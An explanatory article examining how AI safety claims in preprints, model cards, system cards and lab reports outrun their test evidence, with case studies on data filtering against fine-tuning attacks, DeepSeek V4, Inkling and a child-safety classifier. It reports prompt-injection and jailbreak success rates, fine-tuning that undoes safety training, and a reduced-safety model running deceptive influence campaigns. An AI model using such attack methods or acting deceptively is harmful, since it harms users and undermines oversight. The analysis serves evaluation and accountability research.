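# Evidence behind safety claims in AI papers, open-model releases and lab reports

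## Safety claims and the documents that carry them

A safety claim is a published statement that an AI model, a defence or a release is safe, low-risk, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. Companies make such claims when they launch a model, and academic researchers make them when they propose a way to stop models from giving harmful help. The evidence is usually a set of tests in which someone sends the model a few hundred or a few thousand requests and counts the bad answers. The claim-evidence gap is the difference between the claim and what those tests can support.

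Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that companies use many of the claims in these frameworks to justify releasing a model.

### Five kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | Check before publication |
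|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Researchers in universities or companies | Other researchers | Moderators look at topic and form |
| Project page | The same researchers | Anyone, including journalists | None |
| Model card | Whoever uploads the model | Developers who might use it | None by default |
| Technical report | The group that trained the model | Researchers and engineers | None by default |
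| System card | The lab that deploys the model | Customers, regulators, safety researchers | The lab's own staff; outside testers supply some results |

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post online before or without peer review. Most AI preprints go to the server arXiv, whose page for *Volunteer Moderators* describes a quick check of subject area and scholarly interest. arXiv posts papers that raise no concern on those points. The Decoder reports that its computer-science section now requires review articles and position papers to be accepted by a journal or conference first. Ordinary research papers, which contain test results, are exempt.

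A project page is a website that presents a paper to a wider audience, typically with sample outputs and a short summary. Large labs publish similar pages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is a web page of seven numbered points about GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. The full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with almost the same seven points. The card's point on alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its developers intend) has a final sentence, missing from the web page, about the limits of OpenAI's tests.

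A technical report is a long account of how a group built a model and how well it performs. The group decides how much to include. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, contrasts GPT-4 with BLOOMZ, an open model. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, training compute or dataset construction. The makers of BLOOMZ published a card for the training data and a paper on the fine-tuning.

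### The model card, from Google to Hugging Face

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, all but one of them at Google, proposed a one- or two-page record to accompany a trained model. They were concerned about systems such as face recognition, which failed more often for darker-skinned women and whose errors were discovered only after they had hurt people. The main section of the card therefore breaks down test results by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. Eight other sections range from basic details and intended use to caveats. The researchers wrote two sample cards, for a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. In the second, they warned that the classifier was not for fully automated moderation and that the artificial test comments covered only a small set of cases.

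"Model Cards for Model Reporting" intended the card to come after a careful review had found that a model's benefits outweighed its risks, so the card was not meant to be the argument for release. The paper concedes that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and says cards are unlikely to be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones any time soon. It recommends using outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

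Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, adopted the model card format after some of the format's inventors moved there (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). On the site, the card is the README file in a model's folder, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* of 2022 introduced a new template and a tool for filling it in. The template has an optional section on societal impact, and Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* suggests questions for it, such as whether the model is safe for children, which requires a judgement, and whether anyone has tested it for risks of violence, which a developer can answer from a log.

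Hugging Face's *Building a model card* tells students that model cards "are not a requirement". A model's own author often produces its scores, though Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* page describes a "verified" badge for tests run on the company's own infrastructure. In a Hugging Face user study, the section on bias, risks and limitations was the hardest or took the longest to write.

The problem arises partly because the format is older than the models it now describes. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original guidance centres on traditional machine learning. Developers can list the ways a smile detector might fail because it has only one task, but they can't do this for a chatbot. Chae and colleagues find that chatbot cards often give a general disclaimer that the model may generate harmful content, without describing a test procedure or any observed failures.

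### System cards

Meta introduced system cards in 2022. According to NTIA, Meta reasoned that a product often combines several models with other software, and that separate model cards leave out how the parts work together. The large labs have since greatly expanded the format into safety reports on a new model and the filters, access rules and monitoring around it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Both models use the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but they have different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser ones. A model card in the 2018 sense could describe them as one model, but a system card also covers safeguards, so it has to distinguish between them. Anthropic ran most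 of the tests itself and brought in outside groups for others.

A developer can publish a system card without releasing the model to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to make the model generally available. System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health-test scores after finding a misconfiguration.

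People use the terms "model card", "system card" and "technical report" loosely, so a document's contents are a better guide to what it is than its title. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls a 200-page document a "model card", while *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, defines system cards as technical reports.

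### Access, refusals, attacks and thresholds

The safety promises a developer can make depend on who holds the model's weights. With closed access, users reach the model only through the developer's app or programming interface (API), so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and shut accounts. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and Chae and colleagues note that the original developers often have no practical way to monitor what people do with the copies. Most models called "open" come with only their weights, not their training code and data.

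A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Labs increasingly report broader measures, such as Anthropic's "harmless response rate", which counts every answer that did not help with the harm, including safe redirections. On single harmful requests in seven languages, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% through the API without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and 99.53% on the claude.ai website with one. The failure rate was about eleven times higher through the API (5.33% against 0.47%), although both use the same weights. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so Anthropic also reports how often Fable 5.1 refuses legitimate requests, which was 0% through the API and 0.34% on the website.

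An attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed under a stated test procedure, and it can vary greatly with that procedure. Anthropic's card reports results for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. On a fixed collection of attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one try and 1.0% with fifteen. Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker that it had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. In those scenarios, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but with 200 tries at each scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40, or 78%. With Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, the figures fell to 2.05% of attempts and 18 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had carried the same 9.26% chance, 200 tries would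 almost certainly have produced a success in all 40 scenarios, so some scenarios must be much more vulnerable than others, a difference that an average over attempts doesn't show.

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a lab considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of catastrophic potential, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones. Test scores alone don't determine whether a model has reached a threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as a notable score. Anthropic considered its automated tests alongside other evidence, including red teaming by experts, and concluded that the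 model "may" cross CB-1. It applies the safeguards as though the model does. It placed the model below CB-2 largely because its testers saw weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and few new ideas.

### Descriptive and normative claims

An invented model, Heron, refuses 470 of the 500 harmful requests its developer sends it from a test called X. "Heron refuses 94% of prompts on test X" is a descriptive claim. It reports a measured result, and anyone with the model, the prompts and the scoring rule can repeat the count. "Heron is safe to deploy" is a normative claim that the result is good enough.

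To conclude from a 6% failure rate on test X that Heron is safe, the developer has to assume that the test resembles what users will send, and that determined people will not get Heron to fail much more often. Somebody must also decide that a 6% failure rate is acceptable. At that rate, if users send a million such requests, Heron complies with 60,000. That might be tolerable for requests for insults, but it is plainly not for requests about nerve agents. More testing would make the 6% figure more precise but would not determine how much harm is acceptable.

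Vishwarupe and colleagues build on this distinction, though they limit their definition of a safety claim to highly capable general-purpose models. They count a claim as normative if a paper uses it in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue for a deployment decision, a model's position relative to a threshold, or the adequacy of a safeguard. One of their examples of a safety claim is "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench" (a public test). On its own, this only reports a test result, but it becomes normative once a developer uses it to justify a release. The rule seems right for papers, but it would miss cases where a company puts the 94% at the top of a launch page and leaves readers to draw the conclusion.

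Comparisons are common in lab reports and fit neither category well. OpenAI writes that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Part of the evidence is a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The number of flags is descriptive, but "better aligned" is a broader interpretation of it. Being better aligned than its predecessor also doesn't mean that Astra is aligned well enough.

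### Four ways to exceed the evidence

Heron's developer could go wrong on scope, certainty, object and access to the evidence, and could manage all four in one paragraph.

Suppose test X consists of single requests in English, and the developer writes that "Heron refuses harmful requests". That claim also covers other languages and long conversations, which nobody tested and where results may differ. For example, in Anthropic's child-safety tests through the API, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests, but behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of longer conversations. The two tests differ in design and scoring, so the figures are not directly comparable, but nobody could have predicted the second from the first.

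A claim can also be more certain than its evidence. Heron's 94% has a margin of about two percentage points either side from sampling error alone. Even if Heron had refused all 500 requests, that would not show that it "never" complies. By a standard approximation called the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 500 trials that is 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million requests, and the bound holds only for requests like those in the test. OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra card six days after publication, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Small changes in wording can mark large changes in certainty. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability, according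 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it wrote that Astra meets the threshold, which is a claim that needs much more evidence.

Sometimes a safety claim is about something other than what was tested. The developer might test Heron behind a filter and then release the open weights, which come without the filter. OpenAI, by contrast, tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) without its production safeguards, so those scores probably understate the protection around the deployed product. The test subjects can also differ from the people the claim is about. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run deceptive influence campaigns, and the model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Claude models played the targets, which is partly why Anthropic called the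 result inconclusive as evidence about real people.

Readers cannot inspect some of the evidence behind safety claims. Heron's developer might write that outside experts found no meaningful help with weapons, but publish neither the protocol nor the threshold for "meaningful". Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers almost never publish these details for such expert tests. There can be good reasons for this, since a set of weapons questions may itself be dangerous to release. Unlike with the other gaps, the claim may be well founded, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is.

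### Unsupported, unverifiable and false

A claim is unsupported if the evidence given does not establish it, unverifiable if readers cannot get what they would need to check it, and false if it does not match the facts. "Heron is safe to deploy" is unsupported because it rests on 500 English prompts, and the sentence about the outside experts is unverifiable, but both might be true. Some descriptive claims are false, including some of the first health scores OpenAI published for Astra.

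Researchers who study safety claims usually check whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often do not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer. The system with the lower rate may still be the safer one. Simula reviewed Anthropic's card for transparency and verifiability, and did not set out to evaluate the models. To show that a claim about Heron is false, somebody has to attack Heron successfully. So a study that finds half of a set of claims unsupported has not shown that half are false, and a claim whose evidence is all public can still prove false when a better attacker tests the system.

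## How papers, open-model cards and lab reports word safety results

Readers can compare how two documents describe the same test by looking at five features of the wording: the verb ("shows", "suggests" or "cannot rule out"), the scope of the claim, the comparison the writers chose, the conditions they attach, and where they put the limitations. Reading a few chosen documents closely can reveal patterns in these features, but not how common the patterns are.

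### One experiment, six descriptions

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo its safety training by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new text). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a safeguard that might be harder to undo. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data so that the model would never learn the material. The team came from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models.

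The researchers compiled a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. With the strong filter, they removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. The weak filter differed only in the final phase, where they kept flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering.

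The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% on these, the weakly filtered one 34.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%. Guessing would give 25%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the three models scored 36.3%, 26.8% and 24.4%.

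The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning each one on the threat-related documents for about 10,000 steps (updates of the weights), using 305 million tokens, or word fragments. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a web article on the same work, all the models improved on the test, but the filtered ones stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. The team also attacked a model protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a forbidden topic. That model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning.

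The first author, Kyle O'Brien, summarised all this in a forum post of a few hundred words, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. The UK AI Security Institute covered it in a longer post on open models, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The University of Oxford put out a press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025).

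| Document | Wording of the tampering result | Mentions that scores rose after tampering | Mentions that filtered models can use dangerous facts in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, abstract | "substantial resistance"; ahead of other defences "by over an order of magnitude" | No | Yes |
| EleutherAI, web article | "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness" | Yes | Yes |
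| O'Brien, forum post | "significantly more tamper-resistant than current safeguards" | Yes | Yes |
| EleutherAI, model card | "resistant to tampering", "in our experimental setup" | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, post | "over 10x more effective" | No | No |
| University of Oxford, press release | "over ten times more effective"; "surviving 10,000 steps" | No | No |

### Where the tenfold figure comes from

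The abstract gives no unit for "over an order of magnitude". An appendix table listing the longest fine-tuning attacks in earlier studies does not establish the figure, because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, it records how long researchers kept attacking, not how long the defences held. O'Brien and colleagues ran 10,000 steps, only about three times the 3,000 steps of the longest earlier attack. Two other teams ran about 1,500, and the rest ran between 8 and 1,000.

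The comparison with circuit breaking supports the figure better, as do earlier findings that several hundred steps or fewer could undo existing defences. If one defence fails within several hundred steps and a filtered model still knows less than an unfiltered one after 10,000, filtering has lasted more than ten times as long. The figure is therefore defensible as a statement about attack length.

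The institute and the university both replaced the order of magnitude with "more effective", and neither says what unit this is measured in. Someone who reads that filtering is ten times more effective could easily think that a filtered model is ten times safer or has a tenth of the knowledge. Before any tampering, the scores were 43% without filtering and 34% or 35% with it.

O'Brien and colleagues write in their discussion section that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and they think that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, so an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable text. That seems plausible, but they did not study how much effort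 a working dataset would take. They also note that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attacker would recover. The institute and the university give the tenfold figure without mentioning any of this.

### How the other wording changed

EleutherAI uses "resist" to mean that a filtered model's score stays below the baseline after tampering. That is a low bar, since a model whose score rose from 34% to 42% would still pass against a baseline of 43%. The team acknowledges this in the web article and adds that it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. In the press release, Stephen Casper, a co-first author of the paper, says that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the scores rose after further training, so the model did acquire some of the knowledge.

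O'Brien also broadens the claim by describing the filtered models as "nearly at random chance" on the biology questions, and EleutherAI's web article uses a similar phrase. This is true only of the harder question format, as a figure caption in the paper correctly specifies. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering removed only 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. One reader replied to O'Brien's post by asking whether the team had tried having a model work out the knowledge from general physics and chemistry, an ability that a test of recall wouldn't measure.

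The documents differ on how large the side effects of filtering were. The paper's abstract reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", which refers to the tests the team ran. In its post, the institute writes that filtering works "without incurring significant performance costs", and a figure caption there reads "without side effects". EleutherAI's article mentions a slight loss on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with the strong filter, and the model card puts the loss at 1.7 percentage points. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much data might affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

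The press release is wrong that the pipeline removed "only the relevant materials", around 8–9% of the dataset. Those percentages are for the strong filter, which deletes any document with two listed keywords, and the team deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. In its own article, EleutherAI mentions "significant amounts of benign data being removed" and is pleased that the models tolerated the loss.

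Perhaps the largest change was from a claim about proxy knowledge to one about dangerous tasks. O'Brien and colleagues write almost everywhere of "biothreat proxy knowledge", because WMDP-Bio measures harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Oxford says in its headline that filtering stops models from "performing dangerous tasks". The researchers did not test any dangerous tasks, and it's hard to see how they could have, since according to the model card these models do not follow user instructions.

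The most important limitation is that the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one when the relevant text was in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote from the abstracts of biology papers, and they gave the models the relevant abstract along with each question. Circuit breaking helped, but fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt defeated every defence they tried. The limitation matters for AI agents because they often search the web. The researchers fairly point out in a footnote that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. Still, anyone deciding whether to release a filtered model would want to know about the limitation, and the model card, the institute's post and the press release all leave it out.

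Press officers don't account for all of this wording. One of the strongest sentences came from a lead researcher, and EleutherAI's article for a general audience describes the rise in scores more plainly than the paper's abstract does. Lack of space is a poor explanation too, since O'Brien's short post includes both the rise in scores and the failure with text in the prompt. Even after peer review, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) kept the tenfold figure, "over an order of magnitude", without a unit in the abstract published by the machine-learning conference ICLR.

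The model card's summary claims that filtering prevents unwanted knowledge, doesn't sacrifice general performance, and makes models resistant to tampering. Readers can check the first two claims against the card's table of scores. They need the paper to check the third, because all the scores in the card are from before the fine-tuning attacks.

### DeepSeek V4

The Deep Ignorance models are research tools and, according to their card, are not for deployment. DeepSeek V4 is a general-purpose model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights on April 24, 2026. Its official model card (DeepSeek, 2026) has eight pages on architecture, licences, use and training data, but no safety or capability results.

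DeepSeek's model card for V4 makes the normative claim that the model is "suitable for everyday use", including general agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out work in several steps. The card cites no test to support this. Its row for the acceptable use policy refers API users to DeepSeek's terms of service, but lists only the MIT License for people who download the weights. That licence is permissive and has no list of forbidden uses.

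The company is more forthcoming about privacy. It says that it screens personal information out of the training data "as much as possible", but that some may remain because the dataset is so large. The card has nothing comparable on weapons, hacking or self-harm.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, has over 50 pages, but no heading in its table of contents mentions safety. Its claims about capability are carefully qualified. It says the strongest version of the model falls "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning, and estimates that this version trails the leading models by three to six months. On public tests of agent tasks, the report places it level with the open models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The report also compares it with named rivals on knowledge and long documents.

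Even DeepSeek's capability claims are stronger on the download page than in its report. On Hugging Face, DeepSeek calls the same version "the best open-source model available today". This may be fair overall, but V4 only ties with its open rivals in the report's agent results, which are more useful to a developer who wants a model for agent work.

Other companies then write their own pages for the model. The chipmaker NVIDIA hosts V4, and its page for a later release, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, describes the model as "ready for commercial or non-commercial use". The next paragraph on the page states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. "Ready" may mean only that the licence permits commercial use, but a business customer could take it to mean that somebody had checked the model. NVIDIA's page for the April preview, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026), makes users responsible for complying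 with the law.

DeepSeek's model card for V4 gives no safety results and makes no safety claims, so in a narrow sense it has no gap between claims and evidence on weapons or hacking. The omission doesn't show that the company skipped safety testing, or that V4 is more dangerous than its rivals. Outsiders have to test the model themselves to find out how dangerous it is, as some have done.

### Inkling and the comparison with existing models

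Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company's argument for releasing them, concludes that the release "was not likely to add material risk" beyond that of open models people could already download. The company bases this conclusion on its own tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do.

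The claim is hedged ("not likely") and supported by several kinds of evidence, but it depends mainly on the comparison with existing open models. That comparison makes sense for a release decision, because withholding a model achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable one elsewhere. However, it doesn't measure how dangerous Inkling is. If existing open models give real help to someone planning an attack, Inkling could give the same help and the claim would still be true.

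The baseline can also move, because each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose five developers in a row each release a model that is 3% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, and each calls the difference immaterial. All five could be right about their own release, but the fifth model would still be about 16% more dangerous than the original baseline.

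Thinking Machines Lab anticipates some of this. It writes that failing to advance the dangerous-capability frontier is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use. The comparison also depends on how well the other models were tested. When a developer such as DeepSeek publishes no safety results in its card, someone else has to produce them before anyone can say that a new model is no worse.

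In the same post, written almost a year after Oxford's press release, the company says it is interested in whether data filtering could reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge. It calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". That caution seems about right, since the filtered models in the 2025 study were small, could not follow instructions and could still use dangerous facts from a prompt.

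### How the large labs phrase uncertainty

The large labs have to say whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold, often before they are sure. O'Brien and colleagues quote three examples from 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that later revisions of a Gemini 2.5 Pro preview "could lead to a model that reaches the critical capability level" for helping novices do harm. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI "decided to" treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

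These sentences need very different amounts of evidence. Google's sentence is a forecast about future models, but it also implies that the current model is below the level, and that implication needs testing. OpenAI's sentence reports a decision, so it would be true whatever the model could do. Anthropic's sentence describes what its testers knew, and a lab could write "could not rule out" after extensive but inconclusive trials or after no trials.

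Weak evidence is enough when a lab uses it to justify more protection. If Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4, the result was some unnecessary safeguards. The same uncertainty is a problem when it supports a reassuring sentence. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, runs one small weapons test and gets an unclear result. It could truthfully write "we cannot rule out that Heron helps with weapons" or "we found no evidence that Heron helps with weapons", but most readers would find the second much more comforting. To judge either sentence, a reader should look for the result that would have changed the decision. Anthropic partly supplied this for Mythos 5.1 by marking a score on its virology tasks as notable, although expert judgement also counted.

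Developers often describe safeguards by what they are "designed to" do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card, for example, describes classifiers "designed to block" image requests that may break the company's rules. A filter that caught only half of such requests would still fit this description. The phrase conveys what the engineers intended, which helps readers understand how the system works, but readers need a measured rate to know whether it succeeds.

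OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* does better than the data-filtering paper at presenting weaknesses alongside results. It covers two open-weight models that check content against a written policy. One table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The table includes comparisons that the larger model loses. On a test called ToxicChat, it scored 79.3%, below the smaller model at 79.9% and OpenAI's general model GPT-5-thinking at 81.0%. The limitations come straight after the table, starting with the point that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. A developer choosing a filter would therefore see the score and a reason to consider something else on the same page or the next. In the data-filtering paper, the remark that 10,000 steps is not very many comes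 well after the abstract and the main results.

### Error figures that users can act on

In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that estimates whether a picture is child sexual abuse material. Platforms and investigators recognise known images by matching them against digital fingerprints, and they use classifiers like this one to find new images. OpenAI also published a model card, which Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call the first of its kind in the field.

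The card breaks down the results by estimated age, race and sex. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed about 38.7% of images in the first group, 2.5 to 4 times the miss rate for the others.

An average could have hidden this gap almost completely. If one image in ten were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, its overall detection rate would be about 84%. The statement "detects 84% of abuse images" would be accurate, but a platform would not know from it that one group of children was getting much worse protection. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the article on OpenAI's card, also led the 2018 proposal for model cards, in which she and her colleagues asked for this kind of breakdown.

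The figures let a user judge whether the classifier is good enough for a particular use. A platform that uses it to decide which images human reviewers see first might flag images at a lower score and accept more false alarms. The figures would also give a platform a strong reason not to rely on the classifier alone. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the card gives substantial detail on the trade-off between missed images and false alarms.

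OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on data from past cases, through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Rodriguez and colleagues draw their conclusion about unequal protection only "if the test set is true to life". They also note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's national database, probably perform differently. Nobody can yet compare the 61.3% with results from other classifiers, because the developers of those classifiers don't publish model cards.

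Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* attributes the gap in disclosure between general-purpose models and child-safety tools to competition. Hundreds of general-purpose models compete for developers, who prefer the ones with reliable information about performance and limits, whereas the market for child-safety tools is highly concentrated. This explanation is plausible for capability scores. But DeepSeek V4 competes in that crowded market and its card has no safety results, so competition probably leads companies to publish only the information customers ask for.

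Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that companies also worry that candid figures will attract criticism or legal liability. They praise OpenAI for publishing the 61.3% figure and call on it to investigate the cause and show improvement. A competitor that has published no figure faces no such demand, even if its classifier misses more.

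## What surveys of model documentation count

DeepSeek published no safety results in its card for V4, but one card can't show how common that is. Several research teams have surveyed many model cards, and their figures for the share of Hugging Face cards with safety information range from 2.2% to 75.2%. The figures differ mostly because the teams sampled different models and counted different things as safety information.

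### Counting filled-in sections

In 2024, Liang, Rajani and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 Hugging Face model cards in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Chae and colleagues, the survey showed notable weaknesses in how developers describe limitations and evaluation procedures. A later team found that software writes part of many cards, which is a problem for this kind of count.

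Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, collected data on 700,072 Hugging Face projects in June 2024 and kept the 456,545 that looked ready to use. They ran a Hugging Face tool that checks whether each section of a card has text in it. Some software libraries create a card automatically and fill it with placeholders, such as "More information needed" or a line about making users aware of the model's risks, biases and limitations. The researchers discarded this placeholder text. That left 15.9% of projects with an evaluation and 2.2%, or about 10,000, with anything about risks. Even among projects that had a card, risk documentation was much rarer than Liang and colleagues had reported, so the earlier count probably included many placeholder sentences.

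The 2.2% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because many of the cards that omit this information presumably belong to exercises and experiments that nobody else uses. Individuals uploaded about 88% of the projects, and only 5.5% had any application on Hugging Face built on them.

### Counting words

Chae and colleagues avoided that problem by taking the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 425 (85.0%) stated a licence and 376 (75.2%) had what the researchers call "safety-specific fields".

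The researchers describe their measure as the occurrence of safety-related keywords, although the last phrase suggests a dedicated section on safety. They based the keyword list on a risk taxonomy by the US standards agency NIST, and some of the keywords are very broad. Those for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include any word that begins with "capabilit". Those for information security include "availability", and those for obscene and abusive content include "synthetic". Documentation that mentions a model's coding capabilities and synthetic training data therefore contains keywords for both the first and the last of these risks.

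This probably explains why the researchers found keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 256 of the 500 cards, more than the 183 with keywords for harmful bias. It's hard to believe that half of the cards for the most popular open models discuss weapons of mass destruction. The 75.2% is best read as an upper limit on the share of cards that discuss safety in words on the list, and the true share could be far lower.

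The count of use policies is more reliable. Only 106 cards (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, a list of things users may not do with the model. Chae and colleagues left out the Chinese company Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would have nearly doubled the share to about 40%. Leaving them out seems right, since people who download a model can't follow a policy they never see. A use policy also isn't evidence that a model is safe, because it doesn't describe how the model behaves.

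### Which developers write about risk

Among the 500 models Chae and colleagues studied, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the cards' keyword counts. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had many keywords, and cards for Qwen had few. Because all 500 models are popular, we can't infer from this result whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones.

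Chakraborti and colleagues studied a wider range of projects, the 7,092 whose size and training data were public (their abstract gives 7,902, apparently a slip). Of these, 23.2% had an evaluation and 7.9% documented risks. Projects with more likes were slightly more likely to document risks, although that result depended on how the researchers transformed the data. Projects trained on medical or financial data were no more likely to document risks than others, which is worrying because mistakes in those fields can do serious harm.

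In the paper's data, developers who reported an evaluation had 149.2% higher odds of also documenting risks. If 6% of projects without an evaluation documented risks, about 14% of otherwise similar projects with one would do so. Developers who reported their model's carbon emissions had almost nine times the odds of documenting risks. Measuring emissions doesn't help a developer find safety problems, so I would guess, as the researchers do, that both results partly reflect general conscientiousness.

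The researchers then looked at 789 of these projects that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking of language models by their average score on six public tests. Projects with more accurate models were less likely to document risks, with the odds falling 53.4% for each standard deviation of extra accuracy.

That finding fits the worry that competition for high scores crowds out safety work, but it is fragile because only about 69 of the 789 projects (8.7%) documented risks, and the researchers adjusted for more than twenty other factors. Leaderboard entrants as a group documented risks slightly more often than the full set of 7,092, so entering a competition doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. The abstract describes the high performers as "less accountable", but an empty section in a model card is weak evidence for that.

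### Mentions and details

Other teams have graded how much a card contains. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face cards into "detailed", "mentioned only" and "absent". More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test metrics. About 65% had something on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias and fairness, but the coverage was often superficial. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes it hard to find the same fact in two cards.

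The smallest survey best shows the difference between warning of a risk and guarding against it. For *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) read ten model cards by hand. They drew five at random from cards that earlier studies had praised and five from the models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, training or results, and six included some assessment of the risks of using the model. Only one described measures to make the model safer or more robust, and none described protection against outside attack. Ten cards are too few to give a reliable percentage, but half came from the praised group, so typical cards are unlikely to be much better.

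### Developers' reports and other people's tests

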